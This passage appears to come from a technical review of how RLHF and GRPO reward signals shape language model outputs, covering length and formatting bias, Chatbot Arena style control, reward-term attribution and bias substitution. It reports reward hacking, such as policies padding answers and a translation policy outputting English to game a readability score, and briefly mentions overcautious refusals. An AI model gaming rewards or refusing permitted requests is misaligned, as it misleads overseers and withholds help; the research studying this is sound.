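Developers noticed early that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect using three sets of comparisons and 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small and old by current standards. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, votes on technical forums decided the winner. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, and which one counted as better depended on the instructions the model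 was given for each, such as a request for an unhelpful answer.

To separate the effect of length from other changes, researchers grouped responses from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token ranges. If PPO improved answers in other ways, a 110-token answer from after training should score higher than a 110-token answer from before. The average increase within groups is the part of the reward gain that longer answers can't explain.

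| Dataset | Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | Increase in reward | Share of increase not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few of the later answers were short enough to compare with the earlier ones. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths stayed closer together and the share was 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already near the length limit, so PPO could gain less by lengthening them.

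Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated raters built from OpenAI models compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. Policies trained on the learned rewards won 58% of the time on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD, and policies trained on length alone won 56%, 59% and 64%.

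The simulated raters did not simply prefer longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer on average than those of the length-trained policies. Training for length must have changed something else as well. They suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to fill the extra space with more description. Without the penalty, the length-trained policies' win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack.

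### From the comparisons to longer answers

The longer response won 56% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. These majorities are modest, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, even among responses to the same prompt. The correlation was strongest for WebGPT, at 0.72, although its majority was the smallest.

To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues examined how the reward models learned. On most comparisons, a reward model's scores for the two responses stayed close together throughout training, so it had learned little from them. Where a reward model was confident, it had usually favored the longer response, whether it was right or wrong. Reward models seem to rely on length when there is little else for them to learn in a dataset.

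They then removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length, and retrained the reward models and policies.

| Dataset | Correlation of score with length, before and after | Reward model accuracy, before and after | Length of the policy's answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72, −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% | 230, none reported |
| Stack | 0.55, −0.09 | 70%, 61.9% | 257, 148 |
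| RLCD | 0.67, 0.62 | 80%, 73.1% | 94, 82 |

On Stack, balancing the comparisons changed the reward, and the policy's answers became shorter than even the starting model's. The simulated raters preferred these answers to the ordinary PPO policy's 57% of the time. This kind of evidence is missing for sycophancy. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data hardly did better than guessing. On RLCD, balancing left the correlation between length and reward almost unchanged, so an imbalance in how often longer responses win can't be its only source.

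### When longer answers are better

A policy that learns to write longer responses may be learning to omit less, and Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length can be legitimate. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that, in a sample of votes from the website Chatbot Arena, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. These counts can't show whether voters preferred the length itself or the information it added.

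Raters usually didn't choose Bharadwaj and colleagues' padded answers, but reward models tended to score them higher. Together, the two results suggest that raters like what longer answers usually contain, while reward models have learned to favor the length that usually comes with that content. But raters don't always choose the better answer when it is short. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used deliberately flawed answers and found that raters sometimes preferred an answer with factual errors to one that was too short.

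Some newer reward models, particularly those corrected for length bias, score short answers higher instead, so anyone tracing long answers in a current policy has to check whether the reward model used to train it favours long or short ones.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, lets anyone enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them or declare a tie. It opened in 2023, and companies soon competed for the top of its ranking. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model with one strength s per language model, rather than one score per response. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes.

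This regression credits a model equally for votes it wins by being right and votes it wins by looking thorough. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's organisers tried to separate the two by adding terms for style:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalised } \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}$$

Here f is the number of tokens, list items, headings or bold passages in each response, and γ is that feature's regression weight. Dividing by the sum makes each difference relative, so a 20-token gap gives a ratio of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The weights are the same for every model and prompt.

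| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

An answer that is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer wins 56% of the time, assuming that normalising gives each difference a standard deviation of 1, as is usual. An answer that is one standard deviation higher in its use of lists wins 53% of the time when the regression leaves out length and 51% when it includes length. Answers with lists tend to be long, and length accounts for most of the apparent preference for lists.

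Style control changed several ranks considerably. The organisers published these figures in August 2024, and newer models have since replaced all of those in the table. (Models can share a rank.)

| Model | All prompts | With style control | Hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
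| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The regression gives each model its own strength, so the style weights depend on how each model's answers vary from battle to battle. This avoids crediting length for the wins of strong models that write a lot. But a model may also write more when it has more to say. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would count part of that benefit as style and subtract it from the scores of the models that explain their reasoning most.

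Refusals are another difficulty. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes that model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noting both GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks and Claude's tendency to refuse too many requests. Refusals are usually short, and Arena voters strongly dislike them. Since the regression has no term for refusals, some of that dislike may appear as a preference for length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the regression to include the number of emojis and how positive the response sounds. As Arena acknowledges, the analysis is still observational, so positive answers may also be better ones.

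Movva and colleagues analyzed Arena votes and found that Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) raises a response's win rate by 19 percentage points, with length controlled. This is the difference between response A's win rate when it has more formatting and its win rate when response B does, so the more formatted response wins about 60% of the time.

This seems to conflict with style control's tiny weights for formatting, but the two analyses measure different things. Movva and colleagues treat formatting as one feature, while style control divides its effect among three overlapping ones. Movva and colleagues also left out mathematics and coding questions, where formatting may matter less to voters. Their regression doesn't include which model wrote each response, so if better models use more formatting, some of the 19 points may reflect better answers.

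### Planting a preference for lists

Regressions on votes can't show what a reward model would learn from those votes. Zhang and colleagues tested what reward models learn by changing the training data. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by GPT-4, and measured each reward model's preference for lists and bold text on 200 pairs of responses per format. The two responses in each pair differed only in whether they used that format.

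A reward model trained on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs chose the version with a list 92.5% of the time and the version with bold text 89%. After the researchers deleted every pair in which either response had such formatting, the figures fell to 52.5% and 49%. The preference therefore came almost entirely from those pairs, not from the reward model's starting model, a version of Llama 3 that often used lists and bold text. The labels reflect GPT-4's preferences, and on similar pairs GPT-4 Turbo chose lists about 76% of the time and bold text about 90%. Deleting the formatted pairs removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

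Next, they added comparisons to the cleaned data. In each added pair, the preferred response had a list (or bold text) and the other was the same response without it.

| Share of added pairs | Reward model chooses the list | Reward model chooses bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs. It probably had such a large effect because only the list could explain the label. Two ordinary responses differ in many ways, and the reward model divides the credit among those differences, so the same number of real votes for lists would presumably have a smaller effect.

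Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against a reward model in which they had planted both preferences. It chose lists 80% of the time and bold text 83% of the time. They used PPO and two forms of DPO in which the reward model ranked the policy's own responses. One form collected these responses once, and the other collected new ones in each of three rounds, updating the policy between rounds.

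| Policy | Responses with lists | Responses with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO, one round | 44.8% | 4.2% |
| DPO, three rounds | 55.6% | 26.9% |
| PPO | 46.9% | 22.7% |

Sampling fresh responses made a clear difference, especially for bold text. The starting model rarely used it, so a single round had few examples to reinforce. By later rounds, the policy had begun to use bold text, which could then be reinforced further.

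The reward model favored bold text and lists about equally often, but PPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 80 and the odds of lists by only 2.4. How often a reward model favors a format poorly predicts how much training will increase its use, because that frequency doesn't reflect the size of the reward gap, which the researchers didn't report.

The planted pairs may not have caused all of these increases either. Other groups had trained two policies from the same starting model on ordinary preference data, and these used lists in 49% and 57% of responses. In a separate test with another Llama model, both formats became more common after DPO even when the reward model was trained without the planted pairs. The experiment gives strong evidence that a few comparisons can change a reward model, but weaker evidence of how much those comparisons changed the policy.

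One reward model in the study shows the risk of correcting only known biases. After its developers fine-tuned it to remove several other biases, its preference for the version with a list rose from 68.5% to 84%. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a separate head for formatting, similar to ODIN's head for length. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% with little loss of accuracy, but they didn't train a policy on the resulting reward model.

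### Choosing models by their votes

Voters' preferences can also affect a released model without passing through a reward model. Suppose a developer trains ten variants, enters them all on Chatbot Arena and releases the one that does best. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models. If voters like lists, a variant that writes more of them is more likely to be released, and searching the comparisons used in training would not reveal the cause.

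Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented that the Arena made this possible. In battles they collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of all their variants. The researchers also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models on the same leaderboard.

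They also note that the version of a model on the leaderboard may differ from the one released to the public, citing reports about Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Outsiders would need Meta's training records to find out which rewards or comparisons made the Arena version different.

Developers plausibly used the votes to choose or train their models, but this is an inference. Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of the private variants, so they used their own models to test how much selection could raise a score. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference well within the margin of error. Choosing the higher-scoring copy would inflate the model's ranking by chance without favouring any trait. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Part of that difference may reflect traits that voters liked, and choosing by votes would then spread those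 traits.

In their other experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures with different shares of Arena data. GPT-4o then compared the model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from Arena. The model won 23.5% of the time with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly.

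Arena data helps on Arena prompts, but this could be due to the questions as much as the style of the answers. Users often repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared word for word the following month. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers became longer or more heavily formatted. A multiple-choice test would also miss most improvements in how well a model explains something.

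LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promises improvements but disputes some of the criticism. Large companies receive more data partly because Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. Using a leaderboard to find one's best model is also not wrong in principle. But the votes then act as a reward, and their effect is hard to trace because the losing variants, which would show what the votes selected for, usually stay private.

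### Overused words

Language models also overuse certain words, most famously "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback is responsible. They gave the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, one with post-training and one without, and had each version continue the text.

The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words before post-training and 51 times after. The verb "underscore" rose from 4 to 125. Overall, 814 words became significantly more common, and the post-trained model used 813 of them significantly more often than the abstracts' human authors did.

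The exact multiples mean little, since 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in a collection of this size. Some of the increases also have ordinary explanations. For example, "radar" became more common because several abstracts were about radar and only the post-trained model stayed on topic.

A more important limit is that Llama's post-training included demonstrations and safety training as well as DPO on comparisons. Juzek and Ward consider the preference stage the most plausible cause, because no one has shown that the other stages lead to overused words, but they didn't test the stages separately. Researchers could do so using models with a public checkpoint after each stage, like those Yao and colleagues used to study sycophancy.

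To find out whether raters like the words that post-training had made more common, Juzek and Ward had the post-trained Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They selected 30 pairs of nearly equal length, in which one version had many of these words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to judge the pairs, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favoured the version with more of the words.

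This difference is statistically significant if the ratings are treated as independent, but they came from about 210 people judging the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward ran a second analysis that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and took it as confirmation. However, the significance they report is for a preference rate above zero rather than above 50%. That analysis gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 13% of the time.

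If the preference is real, training can amplify it even though it is small. A faithful reward model would score the version with more of these words about 0.1 higher, and at an optimisation strength of β = 10 that would multiply its odds by 2.6. "Nuanced" is harder to explain this way. Its use rose more than that of any other word, but participants chose the version with more of these words only 46.6% of the time when that version contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to readers and put them off. If people have learned to associate it with AI since raters made the choices used to train Llama, a new experiment may not show what those raters preferred.

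The study can't show whether raters favoured "delve", because the researchers removed every version containing any of the 21 best-known "AI words". In an earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they had asked 201 people in India to compare abstracts with and without such words, and participants tended to dislike the ones with "delve". Participants may have been reacting against a word that was already notorious, or raters may never have favoured it.

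Neither experiment measured a reward gap or trained a policy. Scoring the 30 pairs with several reward models would take minutes and test the first step of the attribution. Counting these words in the chosen and rejected responses of preference datasets collected before people began joking about "delve" could test the second.

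## Removing and reweighting the terms of a composite reward

Suppose a developer trains the policy that answers the sleep question on a reward that combines a check on factual accuracy, a learned preference score and a score for brevity. After training, the policy writes more lists. To trace this change, the developer has to find out how much each term contributed to it, either by calculating the contributions from the starting model's responses or by training again with different terms.

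### Dividing a change among the terms

Most composite rewards are weighted sums, r = Σ wₖrₖ. The covariance of a trait with a weighted sum is the weighted sum of its covariances with the terms. Under weak optimisation, the covariance identity that Shapira and colleagues derived for a single reward therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] \;\approx\; \beta \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r_k)$$

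Each term makes a separate contribution, and the contributions add up to the whole change. With β = 1, the list example might look like this:

| Term | Weight | Covariance with lists | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy check | 1.0 | 0.02 | +2 |
| Preference score | 0.5 | 0.10 | +5 |
| Brevity score | 0.2 | −0.05 | −1 |

Lists become about 6 points more common. The preference score contributes most of this increase, even though it has half the weight of the accuracy check, because its covariance with lists is five times as large.

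As with a single reward, this calculation needs only samples from the starting model, with no training. But it does require logging each term's score as well as the total, and so does monitoring a training run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows a run in which the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. If that happens with a composite reward, the total can't show which term is rising.

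### Why the contributions stop adding up

When a reward has several terms, the weight exp(βr) is a product of one factor per term, so under strong optimisation the effect of one term depends on the others. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of answer one time in a thousand, and two terms each give it 1 point more than any other answer. At β = 5, either term alone raises its share to 13%, but both together raise it to 96%.

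Terms can also overlap. Suppose the starting model writes lists 20% of the time and two terms each add 0.5 points for a list. At β = 10, either term alone raises the rate to 97%, a gain of 77 percentage points, while both together raise it to nearly 100%, a gain of only 80.

If a term adds the same amount to the score of every list, it changes the log-odds of a list by the same amount whatever the other terms are. Log-odds are therefore better than percentages for dividing a large change among the terms. This division is still approximate, because real scores vary from one list to the next.

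### Choosing which runs to compare

Since the formula also idealises training, the strongest evidence comes from new training runs. The usual ablation leaves out one term at a time to measure what each adds to the rest. For K terms, this takes K + 1 runs, including one with the full reward. It can miss terms whose effects overlap. In the example with two sufficient terms, removing either one lowers the use of lists by less than 3 points, so a developer might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

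Training on one term at a time avoids this problem and needs only K runs, because the starting model serves as the baseline. But a policy trained for brevity alone may give empty answers, which are weak evidence of how the brevity term affects training on the full reward.

A developer who already suspects one term can train with perhaps four or five different weights on it. This shows whether the trait changes gradually or only past some threshold, but it takes several runs to test a single term.

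Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for overlap between terms by averaging each term's effect on the trait over every order in which the terms could be added. The values always add up to the total change in the trait. Computing them exactly requires a run for every combination of terms, which means 7 runs for three terms and 1,023 for ten, but a random sample of orderings can provide an estimate.

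The table shows the results of applying these methods to the three-term example at β = 10, assuming that the starting model writes lists 20% of the time and that each term adds a fixed amount to a list's reward. The share of responses with lists then rises by 71.4 points to 91.4%.

| Term | Weak-optimisation estimate | Trained on alone | Left out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy check | +20 | +26.6 | +16.1 | +19.3 |
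| Preference score | +50 | +65.1 | +59.6 | +60.2 |
| Brevity score | −10 | −8.2 | −3.8 | −8.1 |
| Sum | +60 | +83.5 | +71.9 | +71.4 |

All four methods identify the preference score as the main cause. Their results differ more for the smaller terms. For example, removing the brevity score has less than half the effect of training on it alone.

Every design needs repeated runs, because runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different policies. If the frequency of lists has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across such runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.2 points, and an effect of 5 points would be hard to tell from chance. Running each condition four times would halve the standard error.

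*DeepSeek-R1* reports that training the final model took 41,000 GPU hours, or $82,000 at rental prices, not counting the earlier models it built on. Comparing the full reward with versions that each leave out one of three terms, using four seeds for each, would take 16 such runs and cost about $1.3 million. Computing Shapley values would take 28 runs and cost about $2.3 million. Developers therefore tend to run ablations on much smaller models, whose behaviour may differ.

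### How GRPO changes the weights

The weights in the formula can differ from the weights that training applies. GRPO adds the terms together and normalises only the total within each group. If all the answers in a group pass the accuracy check, that term contributes nothing on that prompt, whatever its weight. When only one term varies, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight, so answers that differ only in their brevity score get the same advantages whether that score has a weight of 0.2 or 1.

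Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much influence each term has. For terms that are uncorrelated with one another, and for a large group, the correlation between a term and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where σₖ is the term's standard deviation within the group. In their simulation, two equally weighted terms had standard deviations of 1 and 5, which gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. The advantage therefore almost entirely reflects the second term.

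Ichihara and colleagues then trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One "translation" was in English and scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. When they divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, readability ended at 0.69 and accuracy at 0.66. A judge model preferred these translations to the starting model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GRPO.

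Normalisation also complicates ablations. If two uncorrelated terms have weighted standard deviations of 3 and 4, their sum has a standard deviation of 5. Removing the larger term reduces the divisor from 5 to 3, which makes the remaining term 1.67 times as strong. A trait may then become more common because the remaining term is stronger, even if the removed term had no connection with the trait.

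Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out another loss of information. Suppose two answers can each earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earned one point or both. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each term within the group, applies the weights, adds the results and normalises again across the batch. Before that last step, an answer that earned both points has an advantage of 1.41. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, uses GDPO because a high-variance term can otherwise dominate the others despite the chosen weights.

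Liu and colleagues compared the methods by training a small Qwen model to call external tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

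All three trained versions had the same reward terms, yet one never learned the format. A plausible reason is that ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which makes a format difference count as much as a correctness difference when the answers in a group are equally correct. Without that division, the format difference stays small beside the much larger correctness differences on other prompts. Attributing behaviour to the reward terms alone would miss this difference between the versions.

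GDPO makes the weights easier to interpret, but it doesn't make them equal to the terms' effects. It gives a term the same spread in every group where the term varies at all, so a trivial difference in a learned score counts as much as a large one. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the format term gives the remaining answer an advantage of −3.75. A term's effect under GDPO therefore depends much more on how often the term varies within a group than on how much it varies.

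### Format and language terms

According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, had one term for correct answers and another for enclosing the reasoning in the required tags. The model reasoned well, but it mixed languages and its output was hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers began with supervised fine-tuning and, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes, added a reward for language consistency to the reinforcement learning that followed.

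The developers tested this term on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency remained stable during training with the term but gradually deteriorated without it. Adding the term left mathematics results similar and made coding results slightly worse. The developers accepted the slightly worse coding results because people find the output more readable.

The ablation shows that the term prevents language mixing, but it doesn't identify the cause. The accuracy reward might favour mixed-language reasoning because such reasoning leads to correct answers more often, or the model might drift into mixing because no other term discourages it. The small loss on coding weakly supports the first explanation. One could test that explanation by sampling several answers to the same problem and checking whether those with mixed languages are more often correct.

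Evidence on format rewards is divided. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, cites a project that trained only on an accuracy reward. With a well-designed prompt, its models still learned the desired format quickly. Removing a format reward in that setting would hardly change the format, but this would not prove that the reward has no effect on its own, because the prompt and the accuracy reward might already be enough to teach the format.

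A format reward can affect accuracy as well as format, so an audit that measures only format could miss part of its effect. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), removing the format reward from the study's training method lowered average accuracy on school mathematics problems in 11 languages from 75.9% to 71.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 64.7% to 61.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

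### Length terms and their weights

Liu and colleagues varied the weight of a length reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and up to 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, 86% of the model's answers to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, exceeded that limit. After training with both weights at 1, about 2% exceeded it with the GRPO algorithm and almost none with GDPO.

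Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed these figures by no more than 1.3 points, and long answers became clearly more common only at 0.25. A developer who tested only weights of 1 and 0.5 might have concluded that the length reward had little to do with the short answers. Liu and colleagues argue that the model learns to stay short first at almost any weight because staying short is much easier than being correct. When they trained a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. The length reward hardly varied after that, so it had little further influence, and measuring its contribution late in training would miss most of its effect.

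They then gave the length point only to answers that were also correct. Changing the weight of this conditional reward had more predictable effects. At equal weights, the condition raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. But a conditional reward makes attribution harder, because the length term now contains the correctness check and one can't treat the two as separate contributions.

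Adding a term can weaken the existing ones. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues added a reward for programs that run without errors to rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct answers short. On one set of contest problems, the share of programs with errors under GRPO fell from 14.1% to 3.9%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 14.2% to 19.3%. Overlong answers became more common on three of the four problem sets. The new term may have diluted the length reward, although error-free programs may also need more reasoning. Under GDPO, the increase on the same set was smaller, from 14.3% to 15.8%.

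Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar result from 2023. Another group used PPO with separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness, and raising the weight on relevance made the outputs shorter and lowered the other two rewards.

### Bias substitution

In these examples, the reward still measured most of the qualities that got worse. A side effect is harder to notice if no term measures it. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when correcting one bias shifts the policy towards another without improving its true quality. Their main example is the length penalty discussed earlier, which had side effects on accuracy and confidence.

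The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward was the score of a Skywork reward model minus a penalty for each token. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps, using four answers per prompt. They compared penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four seeds for each.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
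| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% without the penalty to 65% with the larger penalty.

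Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. Repeated runs were valuable because the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy with the larger penalty ran from 29% to 52%, so a single run could have suggested either a collapse or a modest decline. The changes at the smaller penalty were not clearly distinguishable from chance.

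It is less clear that confidence took the place of length. Mean confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so the model became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already favour confident text, but they didn't count hedges or measure whether the reward depended more strongly on confidence after training. They used only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

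Under the additive formula, a length penalty directly favours any trait that is more common in short answers, even if the trait doesn't affect the reward model's score. Suppose hedged answers are 15 tokens longer than confident ones. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens then gives confident answers an advantage of 1.2 points, which at β = 1 multiplies their odds by 3.3. Training a policy on the length penalty alone would help separate this direct effect from the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher.

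Sycophancy could spread in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement. Their GRPO runs showed no consistent change in sycophancy, but the sycophancy test in those runs measured whether the model abandoned correct answers, which is a different behaviour.

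In 2025, another group applied the same form of penalty to three other models and found that answer quality still declined late in training. Lamparth and colleagues cite the group's report that the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. The group supported this claim with examples but did not compare its policies with ones trained without the penalty.

### Why fixed responses can't reveal the side effects

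Developers usually test a correction by scoring a fixed set of responses before and after applying it. This lets them check that the score no longer depends on length and still ranks good answers above bad ones. But a length penalty's side effect on a trait depends, to a first approximation, on the covariance between that trait and length in the responses of the policy they are about to train.

The effect of a length penalty on hedging depends on the starting policy. For example, if a policy's hedged answers are 15 tokens longer than its confident ones, the penalty makes hedging rarer, but if they are equally long, the penalty has no first-order effect on hedging. A benchmark made of other models' responses gives exactly the same result in both cases. Adding more responses of that kind doesn't solve this problem, which is the one behind Lamparth and colleagues' proof with four starting policies.

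Tests that only count correct rankings also fail to detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, it halves the optimisation strength without changing any ranking. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

They also prove that samples from the policies trained with and without the correction are enough to identify the outcome, provided one can measure true quality and all the relevant traits:

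| | Other unwanted traits stay the same | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Clean success | Success with a side effect |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

Nobody can measure every trait. A test of length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out average changes in those three, but the policy may still have changed in some other way. The choice of quality measure also matters, since the multiple-choice test would not have shown the fall in accuracy on open-ended questions.

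Lamparth and colleagues applied this scheme to 30 published works on correcting reward biases:

| Evidence about the trained or selected policy | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but there were too few measurements of other traits | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence of harm comes from the researchers' own tests, not the original papers. Another of the five, Singhal and colleagues' balancing of comparisons by length, is included because simulated raters preferred the RLCD policy trained on balanced data to the ordinary one only 44% of the time. The second row's 12 works include ODIN, and the third row's 13 include ArmoRM.

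None of the 30 works provided enough evidence to establish a clean success, and none measured how confident the trained policy had become. Many of the works predate the proposed standard, and some tested only reward models, so the corrections may still have worked. The survey mostly shows how rarely researchers have looked for side effects.

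## Rubric items and judge scores as reward terms

A rubric reward can have a dozen terms, which usually change with the prompt. A language model judges whether a response satisfies each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions, where a program often can't check the whole answer.

### One training step

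Before training starts, a language model reads a reference answer to each question and writes a rubric with an average of 7.5 items. It labels each item essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake).

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid correction can cause harm.

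During training, the policy writes 16 answers to the question. The judge, GPT-4o mini, decides whether each answer satisfies each item, and the reward is the weighted share of satisfied items:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 for a satisfied item and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for pitfalls.

In an invented example, answer A works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq, while answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why but leaves out the calculation.

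| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Half | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Yes | No |
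| Warns about overcorrection | 0.8 | No | Yes |

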